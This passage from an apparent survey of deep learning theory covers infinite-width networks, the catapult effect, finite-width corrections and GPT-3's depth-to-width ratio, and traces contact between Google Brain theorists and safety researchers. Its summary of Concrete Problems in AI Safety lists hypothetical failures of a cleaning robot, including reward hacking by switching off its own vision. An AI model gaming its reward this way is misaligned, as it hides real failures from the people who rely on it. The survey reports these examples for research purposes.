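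One of their examples was an infinitely wide version of a 28-layer residual network, which would have been laborious to work out by hand. They also trained a hundred networks of width 2,048 on a noisy sine curve, and the average and spread of those networks' predictions agreed well with the infinite network's.

The calculations still took a lot of computing time. When a convolutional network averages over all positions in the image before its final layer, a step called pooling, computing the kernel requires comparing every pixel of one image with every pixel of another. For the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, this produces a table with about 60 million rows and as many columns, which typically takes 1,200 hours of graphics processor time to compute. Google had enough computing power to do this many times, and the result was the most careful test of the theory in this period.

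### Where the kernels won and lost

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared three kinds of network on CIFAR-10. One was fully connected, with three layers of 2,048 neurons. The other two were convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels, one with pooling and one without. The researchers first trained each network with a small constant learning rate and squared error, as the theory assumes. They then added common training techniques, separately and in combination, to see which ones made the finite networks behave less like infinite ones.

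| Network | Finite, basic training | Kernel, basic version | Finite, best result | Kernel, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46–48% | 58–59% | 69% | 62% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 57–61% | 67% | 86% | 73% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80–81% | 77–78% | 87% | 85% |

In the basic comparison, the kernels beat the finite networks in two of three cases, which surprised people who had assumed that infinite networks must be worse on large datasets. Part of the explanation is that a finite network's predictions vary with its random starting weights, while the kernel gives the average prediction directly. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of 64 fully connected networks, accuracy rose to 58%, the same as the kernel's. Averaging also improved the networks with pooling, and their average beat the basic kernel by about seven percentage points.

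Finite networks achieved all the best results. They were trained with extra images made by flipping and cropping the originals, and a version of this method was also used with the kernels. The finite networks also used large learning rates and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, both of which make a network depart from its infinite-width description. For the convolutional network without pooling, weight decay and early stopping alone raised accuracy from 61% to 76% in one parametrization.

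The Gaussian process kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did better than the neural tangent kernel, which corresponds to training every layer. This suggests that training the earlier layers brings no benefit in the infinite-width limit, so the limit probably leaves out whatever makes training them useful in practice.

The other finding concerns convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, so that when an object moves, the network's internal signals move with it. In an infinitely wide network without pooling, this sharing of filters provably has no effect on the predictions. Lee and colleagues shifted the test images to see whether real networks behaved the same way. The wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as the fully connected one, while a narrower version with 128 channels and weight decay lost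 it much more slowly. Networks benefited from the shared filters only when they were far from the infinite-width limit.

Unlike the four signal-propagation papers, this one gives a safety reason for the work. Lee and colleagues wrote that theory is needed to predict when and how networks fail, and that this affects human safety as networks increasingly drive cars and control electrical grids. Their concern was reliability rather than alignment. They expected the paper to help only "in a small way", and none of the experiments tests a safety method.

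### No feature learning

The small network above also shows why this limit has no feature learning. Each hidden neuron's weight moved by only about a thousandth, and the change shrinks further as the network widens, so at infinite width the hidden representations do not change. Roberts and Yaida describe the trained network as a linear model based on random features and remark that it is rather shallow in this sense, however many layers it has. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, made the same objection to infinite Bayesian networks, because the designer's settings fix their kernel before the networks receive any data. Matthews and colleagues had also warned that such networks lack a hierarchical representation.

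*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example using Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the text around it. In ordinary networks, the lists for American cities and states gradually separate into two groups as width increases. In the neural tangent limit, they look essentially random. The limit also can't explain pretraining, in which engineers train a model on a large body of text and then reuse its internal representations for other tasks, because reusing them doesn't help if training hasn't changed them.

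This matters a great deal for interpretability researchers, who look inside a trained model for signals that stand for something, such as a neuron that responds to dogs, and ask how the model uses them. In the neural tangent limit, they would find the same random neurons before and after training. They could still use the kernel to measure which training examples influenced an answer, but not to explain how a network came to represent dogs, because no such representation forms in the limit.

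Feature learning is absent because of how this limit scales the weights and learning rates, not because of infinite width itself. Greg Yang later found infinite-width limits in which networks do learn features, while Roberts and Yaida recovered some feature learning through finite-width corrections.

### The catapult

The theory also fails when the learning rate is too high, even for a very wide network. Engineers had long noticed that high learning rates often give better models. A mode's error shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate η must be below 2/λ. Above this threshold, each step overshoots the target and lands farther away on the other side, and in the linear model the error grows forever.

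Real networks often recover. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained how with the same small network of n hidden neurons. Its exact training equations are short:

new f = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

In the infinite-width limit, the terms with f²/n vanish and the linear theory remains. But if n is finite and the output f keeps growing, f² eventually becomes as large as n and these terms start to matter. As long as ηλ is below 4, λ, the curvature of the loss, then decreases according to the second equation. Once λ is below 2/η, each step ends closer to the minimum than it started, and the loss can fall.

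For example, let n be 1,000 and the learning rate 1.5, with f starting at 1 and λ at 2. The threshold is a learning rate of 1, so this one is well above it. The equations give:

| Step | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The loss rises almost four-hundredfold and then drops below its starting value, while λ ends at less than a tenth of its initial value. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult effect because overshooting throws the network out of a steep valley into a flatter one. The number of steps this takes is proportional to the logarithm of the width, so even a very wide network completes it quickly.

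The model has three ranges of learning rate. Below 2/λ, with λ measured at initialization, training is lazy and the linear theory works. Between 2/λ and 4/λ the catapult occurs, and above 4/λ the curvature grows and training fails. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on deep networks with activation functions, including a large residual network. The lower threshold matched the model's prediction, and the loss rose for fewer than ten steps before falling. But networks with ReLU could train at learning rates up to about 12/λ, three times the predicted limit, and the researchers had no firm explanation for the difference.

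They also conjectured that models trained in the catapult range would be more accurate on new data, because earlier studies had linked flat valleys to better generalization. With a fixed number of training steps, the best learning rate was always in this range. But that comparison favours high learning rates, which move the weights further in the same number of steps. When the researchers gave lower rates proportionally more steps, the residual network still did best above the threshold, but a simpler convolutional network did about equally well on both sides of it, and its accuracy did not correlate with curvature. The evidence that catapults make training stable is therefore much stronger than the evidence that flatter valleys make better models.

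The physicists' method of adding corrections in powers of 1/n to the infinite-width result also fails during a catapult. All the terms of the series grow to a similar size, so no finite number of corrections gives the right answer. The linear theory was still useful after the catapult, however. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network for ten steps, until the catapult was over, and then replaced it with a linear model. For learning rates up to 4/λ, the linear model matched the real network's final accuracy.

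*Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) found catapults with loss functions used for classification, but only for networks without activation functions. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) followed curvature through the whole of training. When curvature starts below the threshold of 2/η, it tends to rise until it reaches that value. It then hovers there, while the loss goes up and down but falls in the long run rather than diverging. A single catapult would instead move the network to a flatter region, where it would stay. If the experimenter lowers the learning rate, curvature immediately starts rising again towards the new, higher threshold. The learning rate therefore limits curvature during most of training, not only in the first few steps.

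The model behind the catapult does not reproduce this. In the example above, λ ended near 0.12, far below the threshold of 1.33, whereas real networks finish just under it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) pointed out this kind of gap in several well-understood models and constructed a simple function on which training does end close to the threshold. In lectures published in 2023, Bahri and colleagues still presented the catapult as similar to a phase transition that becomes sharper as networks get wider. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (2023) treated the catapult and the edge of stability together, as two effects of high learning rates. Theorists have not yet settled on one explanation. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites attempts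 from nearly every year since 2021.

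## Contact between theorists and safety researchers at Google Brain, 2016–2022

Two papers that came partly from Google Brain appeared in June 2016. Poole and colleagues published their study of signals in random networks, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed research problems for preventing accidents with AI systems. Three of the safety paper's six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, worked at Google Brain, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) lists Google Brain as an employer of the theorists Maithra Raghu, Ben Poole and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein.

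By an accident, Amodei and colleagues meant harmful behaviour that a system's designer did not intend. They illustrated their five problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices:

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because people can't check every decision |
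| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory with methods that are only safe in an office |

Most of these problems are about a system's goals and behaviour, while the theorists were asking which functions a network can represent and whether it will train at all. The subjects overlap at one point, since Amodei and colleagues named an "insufficiently expressive model" as one possible cause of accidents, and Poole and colleagues studied expressivity. But the connection is weak, because any sufficiently flexible family of models would have served Amodei and colleagues' purpose, and neural networks were only one of their examples.

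Author lists and acknowledgements don't settle whether the two groups talked. None of the six safety authors wrote any of the four main signal-propagation papers. Amodei and colleagues thanked the Google Brain team as a whole, but the 29 people they thanked by name include no one who wrote those four papers. One of the 29 was the physicist Jared Kaplan, who later worked with Amodei on scaling laws. Schoenholz and colleagues thanked Poole, Raghu, Jeffrey Pennington and George Dahl, but none of the safety authors. The June 2016 version of Poole and colleagues' paper has no acknowledgements. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a companion paper, thanks Ian Goodfellow and Quoc Le, whom Amodei and colleagues also thanked, so the two groups had at least two discussion partners in common.

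*Concrete Problems* remained a standard reference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the original paper's list of five problems as commonly cited, and compares three of them with real cases to find what such frameworks leave out.

### Tools that crossed over

Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, used the theorists' work, but to build better image generators. He and six other Google Brain researchers wrote *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (Odena, Buckman and colleagues, 2018). A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a second network that tries to tell those images from real ones. GAN training was notoriously unreliable. The paper started from Pennington and colleagues' 2017 work on dynamical isometry, which had shown that all of a network's singular values matter,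 not just their average.

They measured the ratio of the largest squared singular value to the smallest during training. In about half of ten runs on handwritten digits, the ratio rose and stayed high, and the generators from those runs often left out at least one digit. To test whether the ratio was a cause or only a symptom, they added a penalty that kept the generator's response to small input changes within a set range. With the penalty, nine of ten runs on CIFAR-10 ended in the good group. The average run improved, but the best runs did not. This is an example of a safety researcher using a physics-style result, though for an engineering purpose.

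Some theorists also moved towards interpretability. In *SVCCA* (2017), Raghu, Justin Gilmer and colleagues developed a quick way to compare what two layers, or two whole networks, represent. They found that a network's lower layers reach their final representations before its higher layers do. Three of the four authors, Raghu, Gilmer and Sohl-Dickstein, had worked on signal propagation, but their tool compares the activity of actual networks and does not depend on the theory of random ones.

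### Adversarial examples and the two spheres

Signal propagation suggests an obvious way to think about adversarial examples, because nearby inputs move apart in a chaotic network, and an adversarial example is very close to the original input but gets a different label. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* points out this connection and suggests tracking how the path between the two inputs grows, but leaves the experiment to future work.

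Gilmer, Raghu and Samuel Schoenholz, who had all written on signal propagation, took a different approach with Goodfellow and three others. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first called *Adversarial Spheres*, replaced photographs with a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The network has to decide which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, an input point lies on. In most experiments the spheres had 500 dimensions.

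A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 10 million random test points from each sphere. Gilmer and colleagues started from random points on the inner sphere and used gradients to search that sphere for errors. They found errors an average of 0.18 from their starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the sphere were 1.25 apart.

They explained this by proving a bound that doesn't depend on the network. Let μ be the fraction of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong. A theorem from 1977 shows that, of all regions of that size, a round cap, like the area around a pole, lies farthest on average from the other points on the sphere. A model's errors are therefore farthest, on average, from ordinary inputs when they all lie in one cap.

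In n dimensions, even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size, and its distribution is close to Gaussian. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, which is a distance of 2.33/√n. Since most other points are near the equator, the average distance d to an error is at most about

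d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a fraction into a number of Gaussian standard deviations. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives 0.21, so making ten thousand times fewer mistakes only doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data, and the measured distances were all close to this limit. Changing the design of the network did not help much.

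Adversarial examples were still avoidable in this problem. One of the three designs squares its neurons' inputs, which makes its decision boundary an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. It classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, they all did. With a million examples, 325 coefficients fell outside that range, but the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰ because their errors cancel out for a typical point. An attacker can search for the rare points where they don't. Even when the researchers started this network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples returned within 1,000 training steps, because training reduces the average loss rather than the worst-case loss.

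The bound is much less informative about real images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay 6.6 units away on average. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 units away. Geometry therefore did not rule out much better defences, and other researchers had already made networks more robust without reducing their ordinary error rate.

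"Adversarial Spheres" is good evidence that theorists and safety researchers were in contact, but not that the physics calculations were useful for safety. Besides the shared authors, the acknowledgements list Surya Ganguli, Sohl-Dickstein, Pennington and Sam Smith. But the proof relies on the geometry of spheres, and the paper cites none of the signal-propagation work. Both lines of research use the central limit theorem, but that is a standard result in probability theory.

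Sohl-Dickstein worked with Goodfellow and Alex Kurakin, another adversarial-examples researcher, on whether adversarial images can fool people. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten vision models at once and showed them to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second. In one test, both available answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the models, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". People picked the class the researchers were aiming for more often than chance. The same alterations caused fewer mistakes when flipped upside down, so the effect was not just due to poorer image quality. Given unlimited time, people generally saw the images correctly. Elsayed and colleagues warned that someone might use the method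 to make a politician look less trustworthy. The study did not require any calculations about random networks.

Others extended the geometric argument. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proved similar limits for any class of inputs that takes up enough space, whatever the shape of its boundary. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) showed that this size condition matters, because a classifier on a sphere in 100 dimensions can be quite robust if both classes are concentrated in small regions. Photographs are probably closer to this case, since they make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels.

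Later proofs returned to random networks, the theorists' original subject. Daniely and Shacham showed in 2020 that random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower have adversarial examples at a distance of roughly the input's length divided by √d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 0.3% of its length, ignoring slowly growing factors. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks*, extended the result to convolutional networks of any width. The proof uses the same kind of inequality as the spheres paper, but for rotations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that this proof doesn't show how to find the examples or give the shortest possible distance. These results apply to networks before training, so they can't fully explain trained ones.

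*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats adversarial examples as a case of misalignment. Researchers had mostly treated them as a security and reliability problem, so this framing brings them closer to the concerns of *Concrete Problems*.

### Uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs

The theorists' calculations were more directly useful for distributional shift, the last of the five problems. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that detect when they are performing badly on unfamiliar data and then act cautiously or ask a person. As a test, they proposed a speech recognizer whose confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech.

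*Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) addressed the same problem with images but did not cite *Concrete Problems*. Its five authors were all at Google Brain. Jaehoon Lee, Lechao Xiao and Pennington had worked on infinite-width networks, and Jasper Snoek had helped write a benchmark for uncertainty estimates on shifted data.

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially on data unlike their training examples, and Adlam and colleagues wanted to know whether this comes from the networks themselves or from their training. To separate the two, they used the Gaussian process limit and fitted an infinitely wide network to the training images with Bayes' rule instead of gradient descent. They compared its predictions with those of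 an ordinary convolutional network with matching settings, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Measure | Trained network | Infinite-width model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 58% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 28 points | 3 points |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy artificial fog | Accuracy | 29% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy artificial fog | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 42 points | 13 points |
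| House numbers | Average confidence | 72% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100, which has other kinds of object | Average confidence | 81% | 47% |

The infinite-width model was much better calibrated, which suggests that ordinary training partly causes overconfidence. It was still far too confident about the last two sets, whose images belong to none of the ten classes it had learned. An appropriate confidence for those images would be around 10%. The accuracies are also low for CIFAR-10. When the researchers tuned all the trained network's settings separately, its accuracy improved but its calibration stayed about the same.

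Bayesian classification of this kind requires slow random sampling. Adlam and colleagues also tried a faster version that treats the labels as numbers to predict and can be computed with an exact formula. On heavily corrupted images, its convolutional form was better calibrated than every method in Snoek's earlier benchmark, but they did not compare it with stronger methods that had appeared by the time they published. Even this version takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long.

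Their most practical proposal was to keep an ordinary pretrained network and replace only its final part with an infinitely wide one. Across many kinds of image corruption, this had a median accuracy of 81% and a median calibration gap of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 16 points for a standard final layer. The best existing combination of methods had the same accuracy and a similar gap of 2.8 points, but the infinite-width layer was simpler and needed little data. With only 5,000 training images, its accuracy was 78% and its gap was 2.3 points.

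Unlike the spheres paper, this work depended on the physics-style calculations. The researchers used the Neural Tangents library to compute its kernels from the signal-propagation formulas. The purpose was reliability rather than control over what an AI system is trying to do, and medical imaging was a suggested use. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) surveyed related methods. It is unclear whether anyone was using them outside research by 2026.

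### BIG-bench

By 2022 some of the theorists were testing large language models. Sohl-Dickstein, Ethan Dyer and Guy Gur-Ari, who had studied the catapult effect together, helped lead BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark). According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions, including teams from OpenAI and Google, contributed its 204 tasks. The tasks include biology, physics, logic puzzles and tests of social bias. Human experts checked the tasks and provided scores for comparison with the models.

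Language models still did worse than people on many of the tasks. Researchers soon selected 23 of these tasks as BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the selection criteria. Each task needed enough examples, a simple scoring method and human scores, and the best reported model had to score below the average human rater. When asked for an answer directly, models including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM did not beat that average.

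How much of BIG-bench concerns safety depends on how safety is defined. Its tests of social bias count if safety includes fairness. Its biology questions and logic puzzles measure ability, which safety researchers need to know about, as do companies that want to sell the models. BIG-bench shows where the theorists' interests had moved, but it does not apply their theory, because writing and scoring such tests does not require infinite-width calculations.

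The benchmark soon became too easy. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models had near-perfect scores on many of the 23 hard tasks, and introduced a more difficult set. In February 2025 the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% on the new set and the best reasoning model averaged 44.8%, but these scores are now well out of date.

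## Effective theory at Facebook and its reception among alignment researchers, 2019–2023

Before they helped lead BIG-bench, Ethan Dyer and Guy Gur-Ari studied how much real networks differ from the infinitely wide ones that theorists can solve. Working at Google, they estimated the corrections by adapting Feynman diagrams, a standard tool in theoretical physics, to neural networks. Two years later, Roberts and Yaida published their book, which is built on such corrections. In 2022, the book started a debate on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment, about whether this kind of theory could help with safety.

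### Counting powers of the width

*Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2019) gave rules for how averages over random weights change with the width n. The small network that illustrated the neural tangent kernel also illustrates these rules. Its output is f = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ, where all weights are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of f² is 1, and if f were exactly Gaussian, the average of f⁴ would be 3.

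The true average is slightly larger. Multiplying out f⁴ gives a sum over four neurons, divided by n². The average of a product of four Gaussian weights is a sum over the three ways of splitting them into pairs, and a pair counts only if both weights belong to the same neuron. With three pairings for the a's and three for the w's, there are nine combinations. In three of them the pairings agree, which leaves two neurons free to vary and gives n² terms. In the other six, all four neurons have to be the same one, which gives only n terms. The result is

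average of f⁴ = (3n² + 6n)/n² = 3 + 6/n

In a Feynman diagram of these pairings, each factor of f is a dot and each pair of weights is a line between two dots. Every dot contributes a factor of 1/√n, and every closed loop contributes a factor of n. If the pairings agree, the four dots form two separate loops and the powers of n cancel. If they disagree, a single loop runs through all four dots, which leaves 1/n. The connected diagrams therefore give the departure from Gaussian behaviour.

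Dyer and Gur-Ari proposed a general rule for products of outputs and their derivatives. Two factors belong to the same group if both contain a derivative with respect to the same weight and the formula sums over that weight. With m factors, of which e groups have an even number and o groups an odd number, the average grows no faster than nˢ, where

s = e + o/2 − m/2

The rate at which the neural tangent kernel changes during training is an average of a product of four factors. Derivatives connect three of these factors and leave the fourth on its own, which makes two odd-sized groups and no even-sized ones. The rate therefore scales with the network's width, n, with an exponent of −1, so the kernel's drift shrinks as 1/n. Jacot and colleagues had earlier proved only that it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

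They proved the rule for networks without activation functions and for two special cases with activation functions, but for ordinary deep networks it remained a conjecture. They tested it on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, averaging over 1,000 random starts. For one average with a predicted exponent of −1, they measured −0.98 without an activation function, −1.03 with ReLU and −1.01 with tanh. The rule gives only an upper limit, and another average with a limit of 1/n fell as 1/n² in two of the three kinds of network. The rule also doesn't give the number that multiplies the power of n, which matters a great deal when applying the rule to a particular model.

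The same counting made training solvable beyond the infinite-width limit. The output changes at a rate set by the kernel, the kernel changes at a rate set by a further quantity, and so on without end. If O₁ is the output and O₂ the kernel, the equations for gradient descent in very small steps are

dOₛ/dt = −Σ Oₛ₊₁ (f − y)

with a sum over the training examples. According to the rule, O₅ and everything after it affect the result only at order 1/n², so one can set them to zero and solve what is left. This gave explicit formulas for the 1/n corrections to the kernel and the output, which Dyer and Gur-Ari believed were the first of their kind. The formulas matched small networks that they trained to tell two classes of MNIST digits apart. Another group published similar equations while they were finishing the paper, and *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extended the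 diagrams to convolutions, pooling and skip connections.

The theorists at Google and Facebook clearly knew one another's work. Dyer and Gur-Ari thanked Boris Hanin, who later collaborated on the book, and Jared Kaplan, whom Amodei and colleagues had also thanked in *Concrete Problems*. Roberts and Yaida thanked Dyer in their preface.

### The book

Roberts and Yaida wanted a formula for the function that a network computes after training. With θ for the weights at initialization and θ* for the trained weights, they started from the expansion

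f(x; θ*) = f + (θ* − θ)f′ + ½(θ* − θ)²f″ + …

where f and its derivatives on the right are those of the untrained network. This raises three difficulties. The series has infinitely many terms, every term is a random function because the initial weights are random, and θ* depends on the whole course of training.

At infinite width, all these difficulties disappear. Only f and f′ remain, which gives the linear model of the neural tangent limit, and the result of training doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. At order 1/n, f″ and f‴ also contribute, and the outputs are nearly rather than exactly Gaussian. The solution is much longer but still explicit, and it depends on the algorithm, as it does in real networks.

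Feature learning comes from f″. In the linear model, training is an ordinary regression that uses the slopes f′ as fixed features. When f″ is not zero, training also changes the slopes, by about (θ* − θ)f″. The trained network is still a kind of regression, but its features now depend partly on the data, because θ* does.

How large these corrections are depends on depth as well as width. Networks without activation functions, which Roberts and Yaida use as their first worked case, show why. Each hidden layer multiplies the squared size of the signal by a random factor whose average is 1 and whose average square is 1 + 2/n. With d hidden layers these factors multiply, so

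average of f⁴ = 3(1 + 2/n)ᵈ ≈ 3(1 + 2d/n)

The approximation on the right keeps only the first correction, which depends on d/n. The table compares this approximation with the exact value. It also gives the spread in squared signal size between networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights.

| Hidden layers and width | Ratio d/n | Exact excess of f⁴ over Gaussian | First correction alone | Spread between seeds |
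|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers of 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.0% | 2% | 14% |
| 10 layers of 100 | 0.1 | 22% | 20% | 47% |
| 100 layers of 100 | 1 | 620% | 200% | 250% |

The first correction to the infinite-width limit is sufficient when the depth-to-width ratio is 0.01, but it is wrong by a factor of three when the ratio is 1. In his 2021 essay, Roberts described this in physics terms by calling the infinite-width limit an unstable fixed point, which means that small departures from it grow from layer to layer.

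The last column shows the drawback of depth. In the book's theory, feature learning and the fluctuations between seeds both grow in proportion to the depth-to-width ratio. A network with large fluctuations may start far from criticality even if its designer chose the right weight variance. There should therefore be a best ratio, at which a network learns features without becoming too erratic to train. Roberts and Yaida estimated this ratio using information theory and found that residual connections raise it, which is consistent with engineers training very deep networks only with such connections.

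The book contains no plots comparing its formulas with experiments. The authors wrote in the preface that they had checked every formula on their own computers and that readers could easily do the same. Readers can indeed inspect the derivations and easily check a formula against a simulation of the same simple network. But the authors' private checks can't settle whether the formulas describe the networks that companies use. Meta AI nevertheless promised in its announcement that designers would be able to choose the best hyperparameters "without any training".

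### What GPT-3's ratio shows

The book's authors expected most useful networks to have small ratios, and later gave GPT-3 as an example. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the largest version has 96 layers and a width of 12,288:

96 / 12,288 ≈ 0.008

The smaller versions in the same paper have ratios between about 0.008 and 0.023, and the three largest versions all have ratios close to 0.008. If the book's theory applied directly to GPT-3, the first correction would be around 1% and the omitted terms around 0.008², or 0.006%, which would make the approximation excellent.

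But these are order-of-magnitude estimates for plain networks, and a few things could make the real corrections much larger. Dyer and Gur-Ari's formulas for the 1/n correction contain sums over the training examples, so the correction depends on the amount of data as well as the width. Lee and colleagues had already found in 2019 that wide networks followed the linear theory less closely when trained on more data. High learning rates can also make every term in the series equally large, as in the catapult effect.

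GPT-3 is also a transformer, so each of its layers contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an ordinary block of neurons. Counting the two blocks separately doubles the ratio to 0.016. Attention also splits the width among many heads, each of which compares positions using its own set of channels. This introduces a second small number, the inverse of the number of channels per head, because the comparison scores are nearly Gaussian only if each head has many channels. The three largest GPT-3 models all have 128 channels per head, and the larger ones are wider because they have more heads, so the deviations from Gaussian behavior don't shrink as the models grow.

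If feature learning is proportional to a ratio of 0.008, the theory seems to predict little of it in GPT-3, unless the constant of proportionality is large. Yet most researchers think that language models work because they learn good internal representations. Either a small change in the features has a large effect, or GPT-3 trains in a way that the expansion does not describe, and the ratio alone can't show which.

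Even an accurate formula would be hard to use. The infinite-width prediction requires a table that compares every training input with every other. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and a table for that many inputs would have about 10²³ entries. The first correction adds even larger tables that compare inputs three and four at a time. So the small ratio is a reason to study large models with this method, but it doesn't let anyone predict what a particular model will do.

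### Yaida's family of parametrizations

The relation between the ratio and feature learning depends on the parametrization, which is the rule for changing initial weights and learning rates as a network grows. The book uses neural-tangent scaling. Greg Yang and Edward Hu had proposed an alternative, the maximal update parametrization (μP), under which every layer keeps learning features as the width grows. In *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (2022), Yaida connected the two with a single parameter, s, which runs from 0 for neural-tangent scaling to 1 for μP.

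Turning the dial up shrinks the variance of the last layer's initial weights by an extra factor of nˢ and raises the learning rates of the earlier layers by the same factor. The network's outputs start closer to zero, and more of the learning has to come from changes inside the network. Yaida required signals and learning to stay at a similar size in every layer, and found that the amount of feature learning then depends on

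γ = L/n¹⁻ˢ

where L is the depth. For s = 0 this is the depth-to-width ratio again. For s = 1 the width drops out. The table gives γ for a plain network of GPT-3's depth and width, along with how much deeper a network must become to keep γ fixed when its width doubles.

| s | γ for 96 layers of 12,288 neurons | Depth needed when the width doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neural-tangent scaling) | 0.008 | 2 times |
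| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.4 times |
| 1 (μP) | 96 | unchanged |

A network can thus keep learning features at any setting of the dial if its depth grows at the right rate, and Yaida advised engineers to keep γ fixed. This means μP is not the only way to get feature learning in very large networks, although that impression is common. It also weakens the argument from GPT-3's shape, because the correction for its 96 layers ranges from tiny at one end of the dial to far too large for the series at the other.

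When γ is small, one can solve the training equations by dropping the higher-order terms. Physicists call such a system weakly coupled. Under μP, γ stays large however wide the network is, so the system is strongly coupled, all the terms matter, and the book's method fails. Yaida didn't take this as evidence against μP and doubted that one setting would be best for every task. Other methods can handle some strongly coupled cases. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations in Mean Field* (2023) addressed finite-width effects in mean-field networks, the family that μP extends to greater depth.

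After the first version of Yaida's paper appeared, Yang pointed out that an appendix to the μP paper already contained an equivalent family, and Yaida added a note crediting it. Yaida's main new result was the rule for growing depth along with width.

### The transformer calculation

The book dealt mostly with plain networks. Yaida and two colleagues at Meta, Dinan and Zhang, extended the analysis to transformers in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023). They followed signals forwards and gradients backwards through each type of block, and worked out how initial weights and learning rates should change with width.

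They left out two parts of the book's programme. They didn't search for critical settings, because residual connections and normalization already prevent most vanishing and exploding gradients. They also didn't calculate finite-width corrections, because the scaling rules didn't need them and including them would have made the paper four times as long. Leaving out these corrections is important for the later discussion on the Alignment Forum, because the book's account of feature learning comes from them.

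Engineers usually give every weight in a transformer the same learning rate. The calculation suggested that, under neural-tangent scaling, the weights that encode the position of each piece of the input should have a higher learning rate than most others, by a factor of about the width. Dinan and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each scaling rule, then ran each rule with three random seeds.

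Neural-tangent scaling gave better accuracy than the usual uniform learning rate and fewer sudden jumps in the loss. Nearly all of the benefit came from learning the position weights faster. A rule halfway between neural-tangent scaling and μP did best, and μP did worst. The experiment used a single model size and tuned each rule at that size, so it is not strong evidence against μP, whose main practical purpose is to carry settings from small models to large ones.

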